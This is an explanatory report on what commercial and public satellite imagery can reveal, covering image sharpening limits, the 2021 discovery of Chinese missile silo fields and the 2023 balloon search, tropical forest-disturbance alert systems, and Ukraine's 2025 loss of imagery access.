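Sharpening an image fourfold replaces each pixel with 16 smaller ones. If the old pixel recorded the average brightness of its patch of ground, the 16 new values must have that same average, but countless combinations of values meet this condition. The program produces a likely one, so it might turn a pale smudge on a road into a crisp white van because most such smudges in the training pictures were vans.

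In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) worked out when this leads to invented detail. A program whose results are realistic and agree with the coarse image can add a false object only if that object would have left almost no trace in the coarse image. They tested this on the sharpening of Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres to 2.5 metres. In one picture they changed buildings in good condition into damaged ones, and the coarse version stayed practically the same. No program could tell from that coarse image alone which version was true. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, they could only blur it, because the houses had left a real trace in the coarse image. An analyst could therefore trust a sharpened picture that showed houses there, but not what it showed of a building's condition.

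Sharpening a coarse image mostly doesn't help find objects smaller than one of its pixels. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) describes a test with dead trees, whose crowns are 5 to 10 metres wide, in Sentinel-2 images with 10-metre pixels. The sharpened images scored reasonably well for visual quality but were of limited use for finding the trees. Sharpening a 3-metre image to find cars has much the same problem.

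The detection scores support the same conclusion. Shermeyer and Van Etten sharpened their images and retrained the detectors. With 30-centimetre images sharpened to 15 centimetres, the average score over all types of object rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Depending on the sharpening method, the score went from 0.21 to between 0.22 and 0.25 at 2.4 metres, and from 0.11 to between 0.10 and 0.13 at 4.8 metres, which is within the range of chance. Even the gain at 30 centimetres may come from the larger picture that sharpening produces rather than from recovered detail, because their detector did better with objects that spanned more pixels.

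Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah (2026), in *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*, checked for this by comparing four sharpening networks with plain enlargement, which fills in new pixels by smoothing between the old ones. Sharpening changed the F1 score for finding changes to buildings by between −0.015 and +0.024, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also compared pairs of images of an unchanged scene that differed only in noise or compression. Sharpening made the differences between the images 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, while plain enlargement reduced them to 0.82 to 0.86 of their original size. Sharpened images would therefore cause more false alarms in a system that looks for new construction.

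Shrinking the sharpened image again and comparing it with the original reveals little of the error. In the same study, at least 99.7% of the error was in patterns that average to zero within each coarse pixel, so shrinking the image removes them.

By contrast, *InfScene-SR* (2026) looked for inserted or deleted objects in its sharpened satellite images and found none. A program that divides images into regions scored 0.755 on the sharpened images and 0.758 on real sharp ones. But it also scored 0.725 on images that had only been enlarged, so the task needed little fine detail. Dividing an image into regions is also a different task from finding a truck.

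Merging several coarse images is sounder than sharpening one. Each pass samples the ground at slightly different points, so a series contains real information that a single image lacks. *MuS2* (Kowaleczko, Tarasiewicz and colleagues, 2022) provides a test of this method that checks merged Sentinel-2 images against sharper ones from WorldView-2. *SuperF* (2025) has a demonstration that merges cloud-free Sentinel-2 images of any place a user chooses. But the object has to stay put while the satellite collects the images. Merging might improve the picture of a finished building, but it would blur or erase a truck that had come and gone, and waiting for several clear passes would delay the discovery of a new clearing.

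Sharpening can make the daily 3-metre images easier to look at, but it does not make them a substitute for half-metre images. An analyst who finds a suspicious vehicle in a sharpened image still has to order one taken at half-metre resolution.

The table gives the limits for ordinary, unsharpened images. The evidence for its entries on buildings, plots and roads is weaker than for those on vehicles. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah say, without testing it, that 10-metre pixels may separate fields but not the tracks between them, and that tracks, individual buildings and vehicles become detectable at 1 metre. The 3-metre entries for plots and roads are inferences from that statement and from the blur that Kim and colleagues measured.

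| Target | At 30 to 50 cm | Source | At 3 m | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No; cars are about the smallest detectable objects | Froidevaux and colleagues | No | Follows from Froidevaux and colleagues |
| Parked car | Yes, but programs miss a fifth or more | Froidevaux and colleagues; Van Etten | No | Van Etten |
| Truck | Yes; at 30 cm an analyst may also identify the type | Shermeyer and Van Etten; Scott and colleagues | Only when moving fast, and then about half of those with a visible streak | Van Etten |
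| Small building | Yes | Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah | Often, though close neighbours may merge | *GlobalBuildingMap*; Kim and colleagues |
| Cleared plot | Yes | Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah | Yes, if it is a few tens of metres across | Inferred from Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah |
| New road | Yes, including narrow tracks | Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah | Yes through forest; a narrow track is doubtful | Inferred from Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah; Kim and colleagues |

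## How China's missile silo fields and a balloon were found in satellite images

A large building site is easily visible in a 3-metre image, and under clear skies Planet's Dove satellites usually photograph one within a day or two of the first earthworks. But it can take months for anyone to notice the site in the images. In 2021, analysts using commercial and free public images found three fields of missile silos under construction in northern China, the first of them about 15 months after work had begun. In 2023, a small American company traced a Chinese balloon back across the Pacific using pictures in Planet's archive that nobody had remarked on when they were taken.

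### Three silo fields in one summer

In February 2021 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks nuclear weapons, reported 16 missile silos at Jilantai, a training area in Inner Mongolia, according to RUSI's *De-constructing Talk on Missile Silo Construction in China* (2021). Builders had covered the shafts with large domes while they worked. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on China's nuclear forces at the Middlebury Institute in California, asked a student, Decker Eveleth, to look for similar patterns elsewhere, according to *Satellite images reveal nearly 120 new missile silos in China*. The two spent weeks searching commercial images of northwestern China. On 30 June, The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) reported the silos Eveleth had found near the city of Yumen.

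In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth count 120 silos about 3 km apart across some 700 square miles (1,800 km²) of desert. They recognised the domes in Planet's 3-metre images. They argue that the field could not have been discovered with sharper satellites, because each image covered only about 30 square miles. Someone would have needed 23 images to cover the field, and would have had to know where to order them.

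Knowing the pattern made the search feasible for one person. About 1,600 SuperDove scenes cover a million square kilometres of desert, so an analyst spending a minute on each could look through them all in about 27 hours. The domes stay up for months, so a single recent picture of each place is enough.

Work at Yumen began in March 2020, although most of it took place after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth, both specialists, at first told people that it had all begun after February 2021. They corrected the date after they looked more closely at older images of the site and found the first year of construction, which they had overlooked.

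Analysts found the next two fields within six weeks. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) spotted one near Hami, 380 km northwest of Yumen, and the group published the finding on 26 July. According to its report, *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, crews had put domes over at least 14 silos and cleared soil for another 19, in a grid that could eventually hold about 110. The group dated the start of work to early March 2021, but Kristensen and Korda (2021) later put it in February.

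Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, identified a third field at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* dates his report to 12 August. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Lee used free Sentinel-2 images with 10-metre pixels, taken from 16 May to 9 August. He recognised the site because its footprint resembled those at Jilantai, Yumen and Hami. Once analysts knew the layout, they could use images coarser than Planet's, though they still needed images that covered a wide area.

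### Confirming what the images showed

The White House and the Pentagon did not answer The Washington Post's questions in June. By late July the Pentagon appeared to agree that the first two sites were silo fields, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. On 12 August Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, publicly described both sites as part of an "explosive" expansion of China's nuclear forces (The Washington Times (2021)). TWZ's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reports that he also urged outside analysts to keep searching.

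The Washington Times added that American intelligence agencies had identified a third field, presumably the one at Hanggin Banner, in the previous several weeks. The dates analysts published their finds therefore show when the public learned of the fields, but governments with their own satellites may have known earlier.

China did not confirm or deny that it was building silos. The state-owned Global Times reported suggestions that the structures were wind turbine foundations. The images make this less likely, because they show circular pits at some sites before the domes went up, and trenches running from each suspected control centre to ten sites. Eveleth also argued, in The National Interest's *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?*, that no civilian project would need so many evenly spaced domes. But he and Lewis agree that analysts can hardly tell from images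 which silos will hold missiles.

### Tracing the balloon backwards

People on the ground first saw the balloon over Montana on 1 February 2023, and an American fighter shot it down three days later (NPR (2023)). Satellite images played no part in its public discovery. The US military had tracked it since soon after its launch, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Boing Boing's *U.S. tracked Chinese spy balloon from takeoff* (2023).

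Corey Jaskolski, the founder of Synthetaic, began looking for the balloon in Planet's images about a week after he heard the news. His software, RAIC, takes one example picture and searches a large collection for anything similar. The user marks which results are right, and the software uses those marks to search again.

Jaskolski had no satellite picture of the balloon to use as the example, so he drew one. A Dove records its colours at slightly different moments, so he drew overlapping red, green and blue circles. RAIC found the balloon using the drawing, but he later told Ashley Smart of BizTimes Milwaukee that it was "really quite wrong". He had allowed for the wind, but the satellite's own motion has a far greater effect on the apparent position of an object high above the ground. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (Keto and Watters, 2024) found that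 the balloon appeared to move across the ground at about 340 metres a second. It was only about 40 metres wide and appeared to move about 120 metres between colour bands, so it showed up as separate dots.

Jaskolski started with images of South Carolina taken before the balloon came down there. On 11 February, RAIC returned a match within two minutes, in a picture taken about two hours before the fighter attacked (SpaceNews). The company then worked backwards, using wind models and social media reports to estimate where the balloon had been on each earlier day. By 17 February it had four matches, the earliest in Canada.

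A moving object is harder to search for than a building, because a picture of the right place on the wrong day won't show it. The wind models helped link each place to a date, but their errors grew with the time between matches. If the possible error in the balloon's position doubles, the area to search quadruples. Synthetaic lost the balloon's track over Alaska.

The team then loaded seven days of images covering eastern China, Taiwan, the Koreas, much of Japan and the surrounding seas, about 60 terabytes of data. *How we tracked the Chinese balloon in satellite data* reports that this search found the balloon again in the Philippine Sea. Its author, Weil, was a senior executive at Planet, and the article includes Jaskolski's account. The company eventually made 12 detections, the earliest from 15 January, when the balloon was 25 km off the Chinese island of Hainan. The published dates leave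 a gap from 21 to 31 January. The balloon was probably over the North Pacific and Alaska for most of that time, and Doves take few pictures of open ocean.

Jaskolski says the search covered a total of about 300 million km², twice the Earth's land surface. That seems high unless he counted overlapping pictures several times, because the region in East Asia measures perhaps 10 million km², and seven days of pictures of it would total about 70 million km². Sorabatake's *What can be achieved with satellite data and AI* describes a much smaller search of more than 2,400 images, at about 400 a day. These could cover at most 1.5 million km², so they are probably only the images from the search over North America.

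New York Times reporters checked the company's results with their own wind models and calculations before the newspaper published the full track in *Tracking the Chinese Balloon From Space* (2023). Keto and Watters checked part of the track more independently. Planet gave them the identifiers of five images over North America, and they analysed two of these in detail, but they did not check the images from Asia. Over Missouri they measured a height of 21.2 km, close to the 20.1 km that Planet had reported over South Dakota. Over British Columbia, snow had left no visible features on the ground, and Planet's software had lined up the colours on the balloon itself. This produced physically impossible positions, even though the balloon was easy to see.

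### How long each step took

| Case | Start of activity | Start to first usable image | First image to discovery | Discovery to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen silos | March 2020 | Days (estimate) | About 15 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Hami silos | February or March 2021 | Days (estimate) | About 5 months | 17 days at most |
| Hanggin Banner silos | By mid-May 2021 | Days (estimate) | About 3 months | Same day, from unnamed officials |
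| Balloon | About 15 January 2023 | Hours (estimate) | 27 days | Confirmed 8 days before the discovery |

The discovery dates for the silo fields are publication dates. The analysts must have spotted each field somewhat earlier, so the delays in the fourth column are slightly too long. Most of the construction at Yumen took place in the four months before publication, so the delay after the site became large and obvious was closer to four months than 15.

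Nobody can measure the first interval properly, because analysts took the starting dates from the satellite images. If crews worked for a week before the ground looked any different, that week is missing from the table. The estimate of "days" is based on how often the satellites pass over and on the region's clear skies.

The apparent drop in the delay from 15 months to three is weak evidence that analysts had become faster. They reported all three fields within six weeks of one another, so the fields China started later were bound to have shorter delays. Korda and Lee did benefit from knowing what the first field looked like.

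The balloon's 27 days run from when the earliest picture of it was taken to when Jaskolski first found it, in a later picture. Synthetaic found the earliest picture after 17 February and before the Times published on 20 March, between 33 and 64 days after a Dove had taken it. In this case confirmation came before either find, because China had acknowledged the balloon on 3 February.

According to Taiwan News, Synthetaic later worked with the BBC programme Panorama to search the archive for earlier flights, and found another balloon that a satellite had photographed in September 2021. The picture had been in the archive unnoticed for at least a year and a half.

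### Searching for a known object and noticing a new one

Eveleth and Jaskolski both knew what they were looking for and roughly where to look. Someone watching for new activity anywhere on Earth would know neither. Covering all the land once takes about 230,000 SuperDove scenes. Checking each scene for a minute would take nearly 500 people working eight hours a day. Planet gave Sorabatake a similar estimate of hundreds of people. These people would also have to compare each scene with earlier ones and decide which changes mattered.

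Expectations also affect where people look. China had previously invested mainly in missiles it could move by road, so a vast field of fixed silos came as a surprise. *Why the Experts Missed China's Nuclear Expansion* (Eveleth and Panda, 2026) discusses why so many specialists failed to expect it. The Pentagon's reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 had hinted at it, saying that China seemed to be considering silos for its newest long-range missile, the DF-41. But nobody outside government appears to have searched the western deserts for silos until the domes at Jilantai gave them a pattern to look for.

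A program can examine far more pictures than a person can, but it will also make false matches, as *How one guy's AI tracked the Chinese spy balloon across the US* notes of RAIC. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program makes one false match in every 10,000 km². It would make 150 in the 1.5 million km² that the 2,400 images could cover, which Jaskolski could have sorted through in an evening. If it searched all the Earth's land every day for just one kind of object, it would make about 15,000 a day.

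### Whether automated search has closed the gap

Planet and Synthetaic announced a partnership in May 2023, promising "broad area search and daily monitoring of activity" (GPS Daily's *Planet announces AI Partnerships at GEOINT 2023* (2023)). If software now examined every new picture as it arrived, the long delays of 2021 and 2023 would no longer be typical.

About 170 graphics processors, working at the speed of Van Etten's vehicle detector, could search a complete PlanetScope picture of the land every day, so computing power is no longer the obstacle. A program could also look for balloons without being given a drawing. Keto and Watters found theirs by subtracting one colour band from the next, which removes most of the ground and leaves anything that has moved. If somebody had decided that balloons were worth looking for, running such a program daily in January 2023 could have flagged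 the one near Hainan, along with every aircraft in the pictures.

Automated search is also still partly manual. Jaskolski told Sorabatake that the balloon sometimes appeared as one yellow and one green circle, or bright on only one side, and that he would have missed it several times if he hadn't adjusted the search as he went. But alert systems for changes that people can define in advance, such as forest clearing, work without a person starting each search.

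A discovery in 2026 suggests that long delays still happen. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes an unfamiliar kind of fixed launcher, too shallow for intercontinental missiles but apparently able to fire several smaller ones. TWZ's *Mysterious Rectangle Silos Emerge At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base* says the institute was the first to call attention to the two structures, which have retractable roofs. MiGFlug's *Rectangle Silos Rise at China’s Jilantai Test Base*, a secondary report on the institute's findings, says construction began in late 2022 and a Vantor satellite photographed one completed structure on 28 January 2026.

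More than three years therefore passed between the start of work and the public report, although specialists had been watching the base since at least early 2021. The delay is longer than for any of the silo fields, but two structures are much easier to overlook than 120. The institute may also have noticed them earlier and waited to publish until it could identify them. Nobody has reported running an automated search over Jilantai, so the case is little evidence of how well the software works. It does suggest that, as of 2026, the existence of such software did not guarantee that the public would learn of new military construction early, even at a well-known site.

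The shape of the new structures may be part of the reason. *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* (Faust, 2022) proposed using the traits shared by the three known fields to plan a systematic search for the next one. This is a sensible way to find more fields of the same design, but a search for domes 3 km apart would miss a pair of rectangular buildings.

### Activity that nobody found

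These cases are known only because somebody eventually noticed something, which makes delays in detection look shorter than they are. Suppose analysts find three of ten secret projects 3, 5 and 15 months after they begin, and never find the other seven. The average delay among the known cases is just under eight months, even though a typical project among the ten is never found.

The known cases were also unusually easy. The silo fields were enormous, regularly laid out and in dry, open land, and specialists were already studying China's missile forces. The balloon had flown over the United States in full view of the public. A single building of ordinary shape, in a cloudy region that few analysts study, would be harder to find.

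Secrecy could bias the record the other way. If intelligence agencies find many sites within days but don't disclose them, the published cases understate how quickly a government with its own analysts can find such sites by satellite.

A fairer way to measure this would be to take a list of building projects dated from other records, such as permits or the builders' own documents, and check when someone first noticed each one in the images. This would also count the projects that nobody noticed. Outsiders have no such list for secret military sites.

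## Automatic alerts for forest clearing and other land disturbance

Several public systems compare each new satellite image of the tropics with earlier ones and post an alert where trees have disappeared, without anyone having to request a check of that place. Researchers can estimate how much clearing these systems miss by examining randomly chosen points, including points where the software found nothing. These systems are the closest working example of continuous monitoring for new human activity over very large areas.

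The University of Maryland's Global Land Analysis and Discovery laboratory (GLAD) runs two of the four alert systems, GLAD-L with Landsat images and GLAD-S2 with Sentinel-2 images. Wageningen University in the Netherlands runs RADD, short for "radar for detecting deforestation", with Sentinel-1 images. NASA's OPERA project produces the fourth, DIST-ALERT, which covers all vegetation rather than only forest. Global Forest Watch, a free mapping website from the non-profit World Resources Institute, publishes the alerts. *Turn to GFW's Integrated Disturbance Alerts* (Berger, Carter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the website now combines all four systems in one layer with global coverage.

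### How the software makes an alert

Reiche, Mullissa and colleagues (2021), in *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1*, describe how RADD works:

1. The software takes two years of radar images and calculates, for each 10-metre pixel of forest, how strong the echo usually is and how much it varies. It keeps separate records for northbound and southbound passes, because the radar views the ground from a different side on each.
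2. When a new image arrives, the software adjusts the overall brightness of the forest so that a dry season does not look like a change. It then converts each pixel's echo into a probability that the pixel is no longer forest.
3. A probability above 0.75 triggers a possible alert, which takes the date of that image.
4. Each later image raises or lowers the probability. Above 0.85 the system publishes a provisional alert, and above 0.975 it confirms the alert. The probability has 90 days to reach that level.
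5. The software discards groups of touching pixels that cover too small an area. The limit was 0.2 hectares in the original version and is now 0.1 hectares, according to Wageningen University's *RADD Forest Disturbance Alert*.

In its simplest form, the updating in step 4 follows Bayes' rule:

P′ = P · q / [P · q + (1 − P) · (1 − q)]

where P is the probability before the new image, q the probability that the new image gives by itself, and P′ the result. If three images in a row each give 0.8, the probability goes from 0.80 to 0.94 and then to 0.985, so the third image confirms the alert. If the second image gives only 0.3, the probability drops to 0.63 and the system publishes nothing. A passing rainstorm that changes one image will therefore rarely lead to a confirmed alert.

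The optical systems also require repeated evidence. GLAD-S2 confirms an alert once four clear images show the change, according to Doblas Prieto, Lima and colleagues in *Inter-comparison of optical and SAR-based forest disturbance warning systems in the Amazon*.

DIST-ALERT needs a different baseline because grass and crops change with the seasons. According to GLAD's *DIST-ALERT*, the software compares each observation with all cloud-free observations from a 31-day window in each of the previous three years. One test checks for vegetation cover below the lowest value in that baseline. A second, generic test measures how far the pixel's colours have moved from their usual range, whether or not it contained plants.

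The first test does not flag a field that farmers harvest at the same time every year, because the baseline already includes bare soil. It would also miss a building that went up on the field just after the harvest.

### What each system covers

| System | Area watched | Pixel | Smallest change | Satellite passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD-L | Tree cover from 30° north to 30° south | 30 m | Loss of over half the canopy in one pixel | Every 8 days |
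| GLAD-S2 | Primary humid forest in the Amazon basin | 10 m | 0.1 ha | Every 5 days |
| RADD | Primary humid tropical forest in 50 countries | 10 m | 0.1 ha | Every 6 to 12 days |
| DIST-ALERT | All vegetation worldwide | 30 m | Loss of over 30% of vegetation cover in one pixel | Every 2 to 4 days |

The details of GLAD-L come from GLAD, and those of DIST-ALERT come from Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*. The intervals for the three optical systems do not account for cloud cover. Publishing can add several days because, as of June 2025, Global Forest Watch updated its DIST-ALERT layer only once a week, according to GFOI, an international forest-monitoring initiative.

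When GLAD-S2 launched, Global Forest Watch's *Higher Resolution Alerts Offer More Detailed Picture of Forest Loss* (2021) said it would "soon" cover the entire humid tropics, but GLAD still lists only the Amazon basin as covered.

DIST-ALERT, the newest system, was running normally early this year. NASA's *OPERA Land Surface Disturbance Alert from Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 product (Version 1)* (2026) lists between 8,313 and 9,138 new files a day for the first twelve days of February. NASA released this version in March 2024 and says it has reached "stage 1 validation". This is the first of four stages in the usual scheme for satellite products and means that scientists have checked the accuracy at a small number of places and times.

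### How many clearings the systems miss

Reports on these systems give two error rates: the share of clearings that produced no alert, and the share of alerts where nobody had cleared anything.

| System | Where tested | Clearings missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD-L | Peru | 33% | 13.5% |
| GLAD-S2 | Four areas of the Amazon, 2020 | 15% (21% weighted by area) | None found |
| RADD | Congo Basin, 2019 | 5% of those of 0.2 ha or more | 2.4% |
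| RADD | Four areas of the Amazon, 2020 | 8% (15% weighted by area) | 1.7% (1.5% weighted by area) |

Hansen, Pickens and colleagues (2018) checked 1,300 points in Peru for *GLAD near-real time forest alerts*, with extra points where the software was most likely to be wrong. False alerts fell to 1% when they left out the edges of clearings and alerts based on a single image. GLAD-L missed 22% of the clearing in primary forest and 44% in secondary forest, which has regrown after earlier clearing. The higher miss rate in secondary forest would hinder a search for human activity, since people tend to live and work near previously cleared land.

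The 5% missed share for the Congo Basin is very uncertain. Its standard error is almost 26 percentage points because so few points were checked in the large area of forest away from RADD's alerts. Reiche and colleagues checked 500 points inside the alerts, 300 within 20 pixels of an alert and 300 in the rest of the forest. The whole forest covers 186 million hectares, so each point in the last group represents up to 600,000 hectares. One missed clearing in that group would have counted for nearly as much land as RADD's total for 2019, 775,000 hectares.

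The false alert rate is more certain, but it does not count some alerts that would not help anyone looking for new activity. Of the 500 points with an alert, 488 counted as correct, but these include 46 where the clearing happened before 2019 and 24 on edges too ambiguous to judge. The researchers confirmed a new clearing at the other 418, or 84% of the 500. Old clearings should be a smaller problem once a system has been running for a while, because it will already have recorded them.

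Doblas Prieto and colleagues compared five systems at the same 1,494 points in Brazil, French Guiana and Suriname. A researcher who had not worked on any of the systems examined monthly images of each point and judged that 443 had lost forest. RADD detected 408 of these and GLAD-S2 detected 376. The comparison probably favours radar, because the team chose the points using maps from three radar systems. A clearing that only GLAD-S2 had detected could be sampled only by chance, among the points those maps showed as intact forest.

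Combining RADD and GLAD-S2 raised the number of points detected to 428 of the 443, without adding to the seven false alerts that RADD produced alone. If the two systems missed clearings independently, only about five points should have been missed by both, but 15 were. Some clearings are evidently hard to detect with either kind of sensor.

GLAD-S2 missed parts of open-pit gold mines because its cloud filter misclassifies very bright ground as cloud and discards it. It could miss fresh pale soil or concrete at a building site for the same reason.

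### How long an alert takes

None of these studies directly measured the delay from the first felled tree to the alert. That would require knowing the day each clearing began, and the studies' monthly reference images date it only to within a month or so. The radar passes over every 6 to 12 days, so Reiche and colleagues infer that a clearing usually begins no more than 6 to 12 days before the image that triggers the alert.

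In the middle of clearings, where all the trees had gone, RADD confirmed 74% of pixels within 24 days of the first detection and 95% within 48 days. On the edges, it confirmed 53% within 24 days and 83% within 48. With a satellite pass every 12 days, the first image comes an average of six days after clearing, and confirmation typically takes about another 24 days, for a total of roughly a month.

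More frequent passes made surprisingly little difference. RADD confirmed 66% of pixels within 24 days where the satellites passed at least every six days, compared with 62% where they passed every 12 days. This may be partly because wet soil and fallen trunks reflect radar much as a forest does. If the ground stays wet for two weeks, an extra image during that time adds little evidence.

Customers who need to act quickly can use the provisional alerts instead of waiting for confirmation. In a sample of four areas, RADD eventually confirmed 62% of its provisional alerts, although the standard error was 28 percentage points. Ordering a sharp picture at every provisional alert would save about three weeks but waste perhaps one picture in three, which is worthwhile for a site where a few weeks matter.

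Doblas Prieto and colleagues estimated which system would confirm the same clearing first:

| Area | Main cause of clearing | RADD compared with GLAD-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| French Guiana and Suriname | Illegal gold mining | 41 days earlier |
| Acre, Brazil | Cattle and soy | 13 days earlier |
| Munduruku, Brazil | Illegal mining | 2 days earlier |
| Calha Norte, Brazil | Cattle and selective logging | 32 days later |

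These figures are partly theoretical. The team took the date of each system's first detection and added the time the system would need to collect enough images to confirm it, allowing for cloud in the case of GLAD-S2. The figures exclude clearings that only one system found.

Radar clearly outperforms optical detection in the cloudiest area, as expected. Doblas Prieto and colleagues attribute radar's poor result in Calha Norte to clearer skies there, but their description of the area lists its cloud cover as high. A better explanation may be how people cleared the land. The paper's example from Calha Norte shows a place where people had felled the trees but not yet burned them. Dead vegetation has a different colour from living forest, so an optical system can detect it at once, while Sentinel-1's radar may record little change until someone burns or removes it.

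Wageningen University says RADD can take longer to detect a large plantation than a small field or a logging road. The radar picks up forest edges easily, and a small clearing is mostly edge. The middle of a large clearing can look like undisturbed forest when it is covered in debris or wet soil.

### Small, brief or hidden activity

This method works well in evergreen forest. A pixel of undisturbed forest looks nearly the same all year, so its normal range is narrow and the loss of trees stands out. Cleared ground usually stays bare long enough for satellites to image it several more times. A one-hectare clearing covers 100 Sentinel pixels, so the software can discard isolated errors without missing the clearing.

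The chance of detection falls quickly for smaller changes. Doblas Prieto and colleagues added 150 points from mapped patches smaller than 0.25 hectares, the area of a square 50 metres wide. Their results for patches this small include 87 points that had actually lost forest. RADD missed 30% of these and GLAD-S2 missed 43%. A system from Brazil's space research institute, INPE, ignores anything smaller than one hectare and found three of the 87. When the team ran the same software with a limit of 0.1 hectares and less cautious settings, it found 52.

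Narrow roads can fall below the thresholds. A road 5 metres wide, cut through dense forest straight down a column of 30-metre pixels, removes about 17% of the canopy in each pixel, too little for either GLAD-L or DIST-ALERT to detect. A road 10 metres wide removes 33%, which is just enough for DIST-ALERT but not for GLAD-L. If the wider road ran along the border between two columns, each pixel would lose only half as much and neither system would detect it. Systems with 10-metre pixels should do better, and one of them, RADD, maps many logging roads in the Congo Basin.

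A change must also stay visible until satellites have taken enough images to produce an alert. Selective logging removes single trees, and Reiche and colleagues show a place in the Central African Republic where the gaps closed within one to two months. RADD detected some of these gaps. GLAD-L is more likely to miss them because clear Landsat images of the western Congo Basin can be more than a year apart. In 2019, GLAD-L found 195,000 hectares of disturbance in the whole basin, a quarter of RADD's total. The Maryland laboratory's Landsat map for the full year showed about a million hectares, so much of the clearing did appear in Landsat images, but too late or too few times to produce an alert.

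RADD excludes land that had lost its forest before monitoring began, so it would not flag a new barracks on an old farm. DIST-ALERT covers such land and keeps monitoring a pixel after the first alert. But its vegetation test detects only plant loss, so that test would probably have missed the silo fields in the deserts of northern China if DIST-ALERT had existed in 2021. Its generic test could have flagged the cleared soil because it detects any unusual colour. OPERA has also made a radar version, which OPERA's *Comparing DIST-S1 and DIST-HLS over Non-Hazards* describes as a product for generic change, so it does not need vegetation either.

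No version of these alert systems would detect people who move into an existing building, dig a tunnel from inside a warehouse or park trucks beneath the trees, because the ground looks the same from one satellite pass to the next. A ten-day camp on bare soil might appear in one or two images, and the software would treat it as noise.

### Telling people from storms

None of these systems can identify who or what caused a change when it issues an alert. RADD flags trees lost to a storm, a landslide or a river that has shifted its course in the same way as trees cleared for a new mine. More natural causes can trigger DIST-ALERT, because fire and drought can also strip grassland of its cover. Matthew Hansen, who helped develop DIST-ALERT, said in Mongabay's *new satellite platform monitors deforestation across ecosystems worldwide* (2024) that it provides "a first order of information".

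Alerts are sorted by cause later, and over a smaller area. Global Forest Watch's *See What’s Driving Deforestation Alerts for the First Time* presents a map that divides alerts from 2022 to 2024 in the forests of the Amazon, the Congo and Indonesia into 11 natural and human causes. Its makers planned to update the map monthly and classify each new alert within 31 days. If that delay is added to the month RADD typically takes to confirm an alert, the cause of a clearing may not appear until two months after the clearing began.

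Even if a system could correctly identify every alert caused by people, there would be far too many to investigate one by one. In the 18 months to July 2020, RADD recorded 4.07 million separate disturbances in the Congo Basin, or about 7,400 a day, on little more than 1% of the world's land. Small farms and logging probably caused most of them, and almost 80% covered less than half a hectare. Taking a separate sharp picture of 100 km² for each of a day's disturbances would use about a fifth of Vantor's daily capacity, though a single picture could often include several. False alerts add only a few per cent to the total, and the harder problem is picking out the unusual clearing among several thousand real ones.

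Computing is a much smaller obstacle. Wageningen University puts the cost of producing monthly RADD alerts at about $0.0075 per km². At that price, a monthly update for all 149 million km² of land would cost roughly $1.1 million. However, RADD's method would need a new baseline for each kind of landscape it doesn't already cover.

### Learned baselines and daily images

Some newer systems train a neural network to recognise what is normal. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses Sentinel-1 images and adds a second check before confirming an alert. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. This autoencoder was trained only on patches of stable forest, so it should rebuild forest well and anything else badly, and a poor reconstruction supports the alert. The study finds that the radar's viewing angle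 is often the main cause of false alerts when such systems cover large areas. RADD partly addresses this by keeping separate baselines for northbound and southbound passes.

An autoencoder trained only on images of forest cannot detect disturbance in a desert or a suburb. A general-purpose image model might be able to, because its developers train it on large collections of unlabelled images from many landscapes and then adapt it to a particular task with relatively few examples. Such a model could reduce false alerts and perhaps confirm a change from one image instead of three, but it could not shorten the wait for that first image.

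Planet's daily 3-metre images could shorten that wait in places with reasonably clear skies. If 30% of mornings are clear and each day's weather is independent, a daily scan collects three clear images in about ten days, compared with about 30 days for three radar images at RADD's usual interval. The smaller pixels would also make it possible to detect narrow roads and single buildings. These possible gains are estimates and have not been measured on a working system.

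In the Congo Basin the gain would be much smaller. Reiche and colleagues used monthly mosaics of PlanetScope images to check RADD's alerts, but because of cloud they could often date a clearing only to within three or six months. In a few places they found no clear image for all of 2019 and had to use the radar images they were trying to check.

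## Who can command the satellites or withhold their images

The forest alert systems use images from public satellites, which anyone can normally download for free. Planet and Vantor release their images only to account holders, and someone other than the user may be able to close an account. Ukrainian users lost access this way in March 2025, while their country was at war.

### Ukraine's suspended accounts

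Ukrainians used images from Maxar, now Vantor, to track Russian troops and assess damage in the occupied territories and in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine's Access To Satellite Imagery*. The Ukrainian accounts that lost access belonged to Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), a programme through which the US government shares commercial images it has paid for.

News of a US freeze on intelligence sharing with Ukraine broke on 5 March 2025. Ukrainian users then received notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request" (Euromaidan Press, *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*, 2025). On 7 March the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery for the US government, confirmed that it had "temporarily suspended" Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery (AFP, *US halts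 commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv*, 2025).

Maxar and the agency both said the government had made the decision to block Ukraine's access to the imagery, and Maxar added that nothing had changed for its other customers. Some news outlets blamed the company in their headlines, including DW in *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025).

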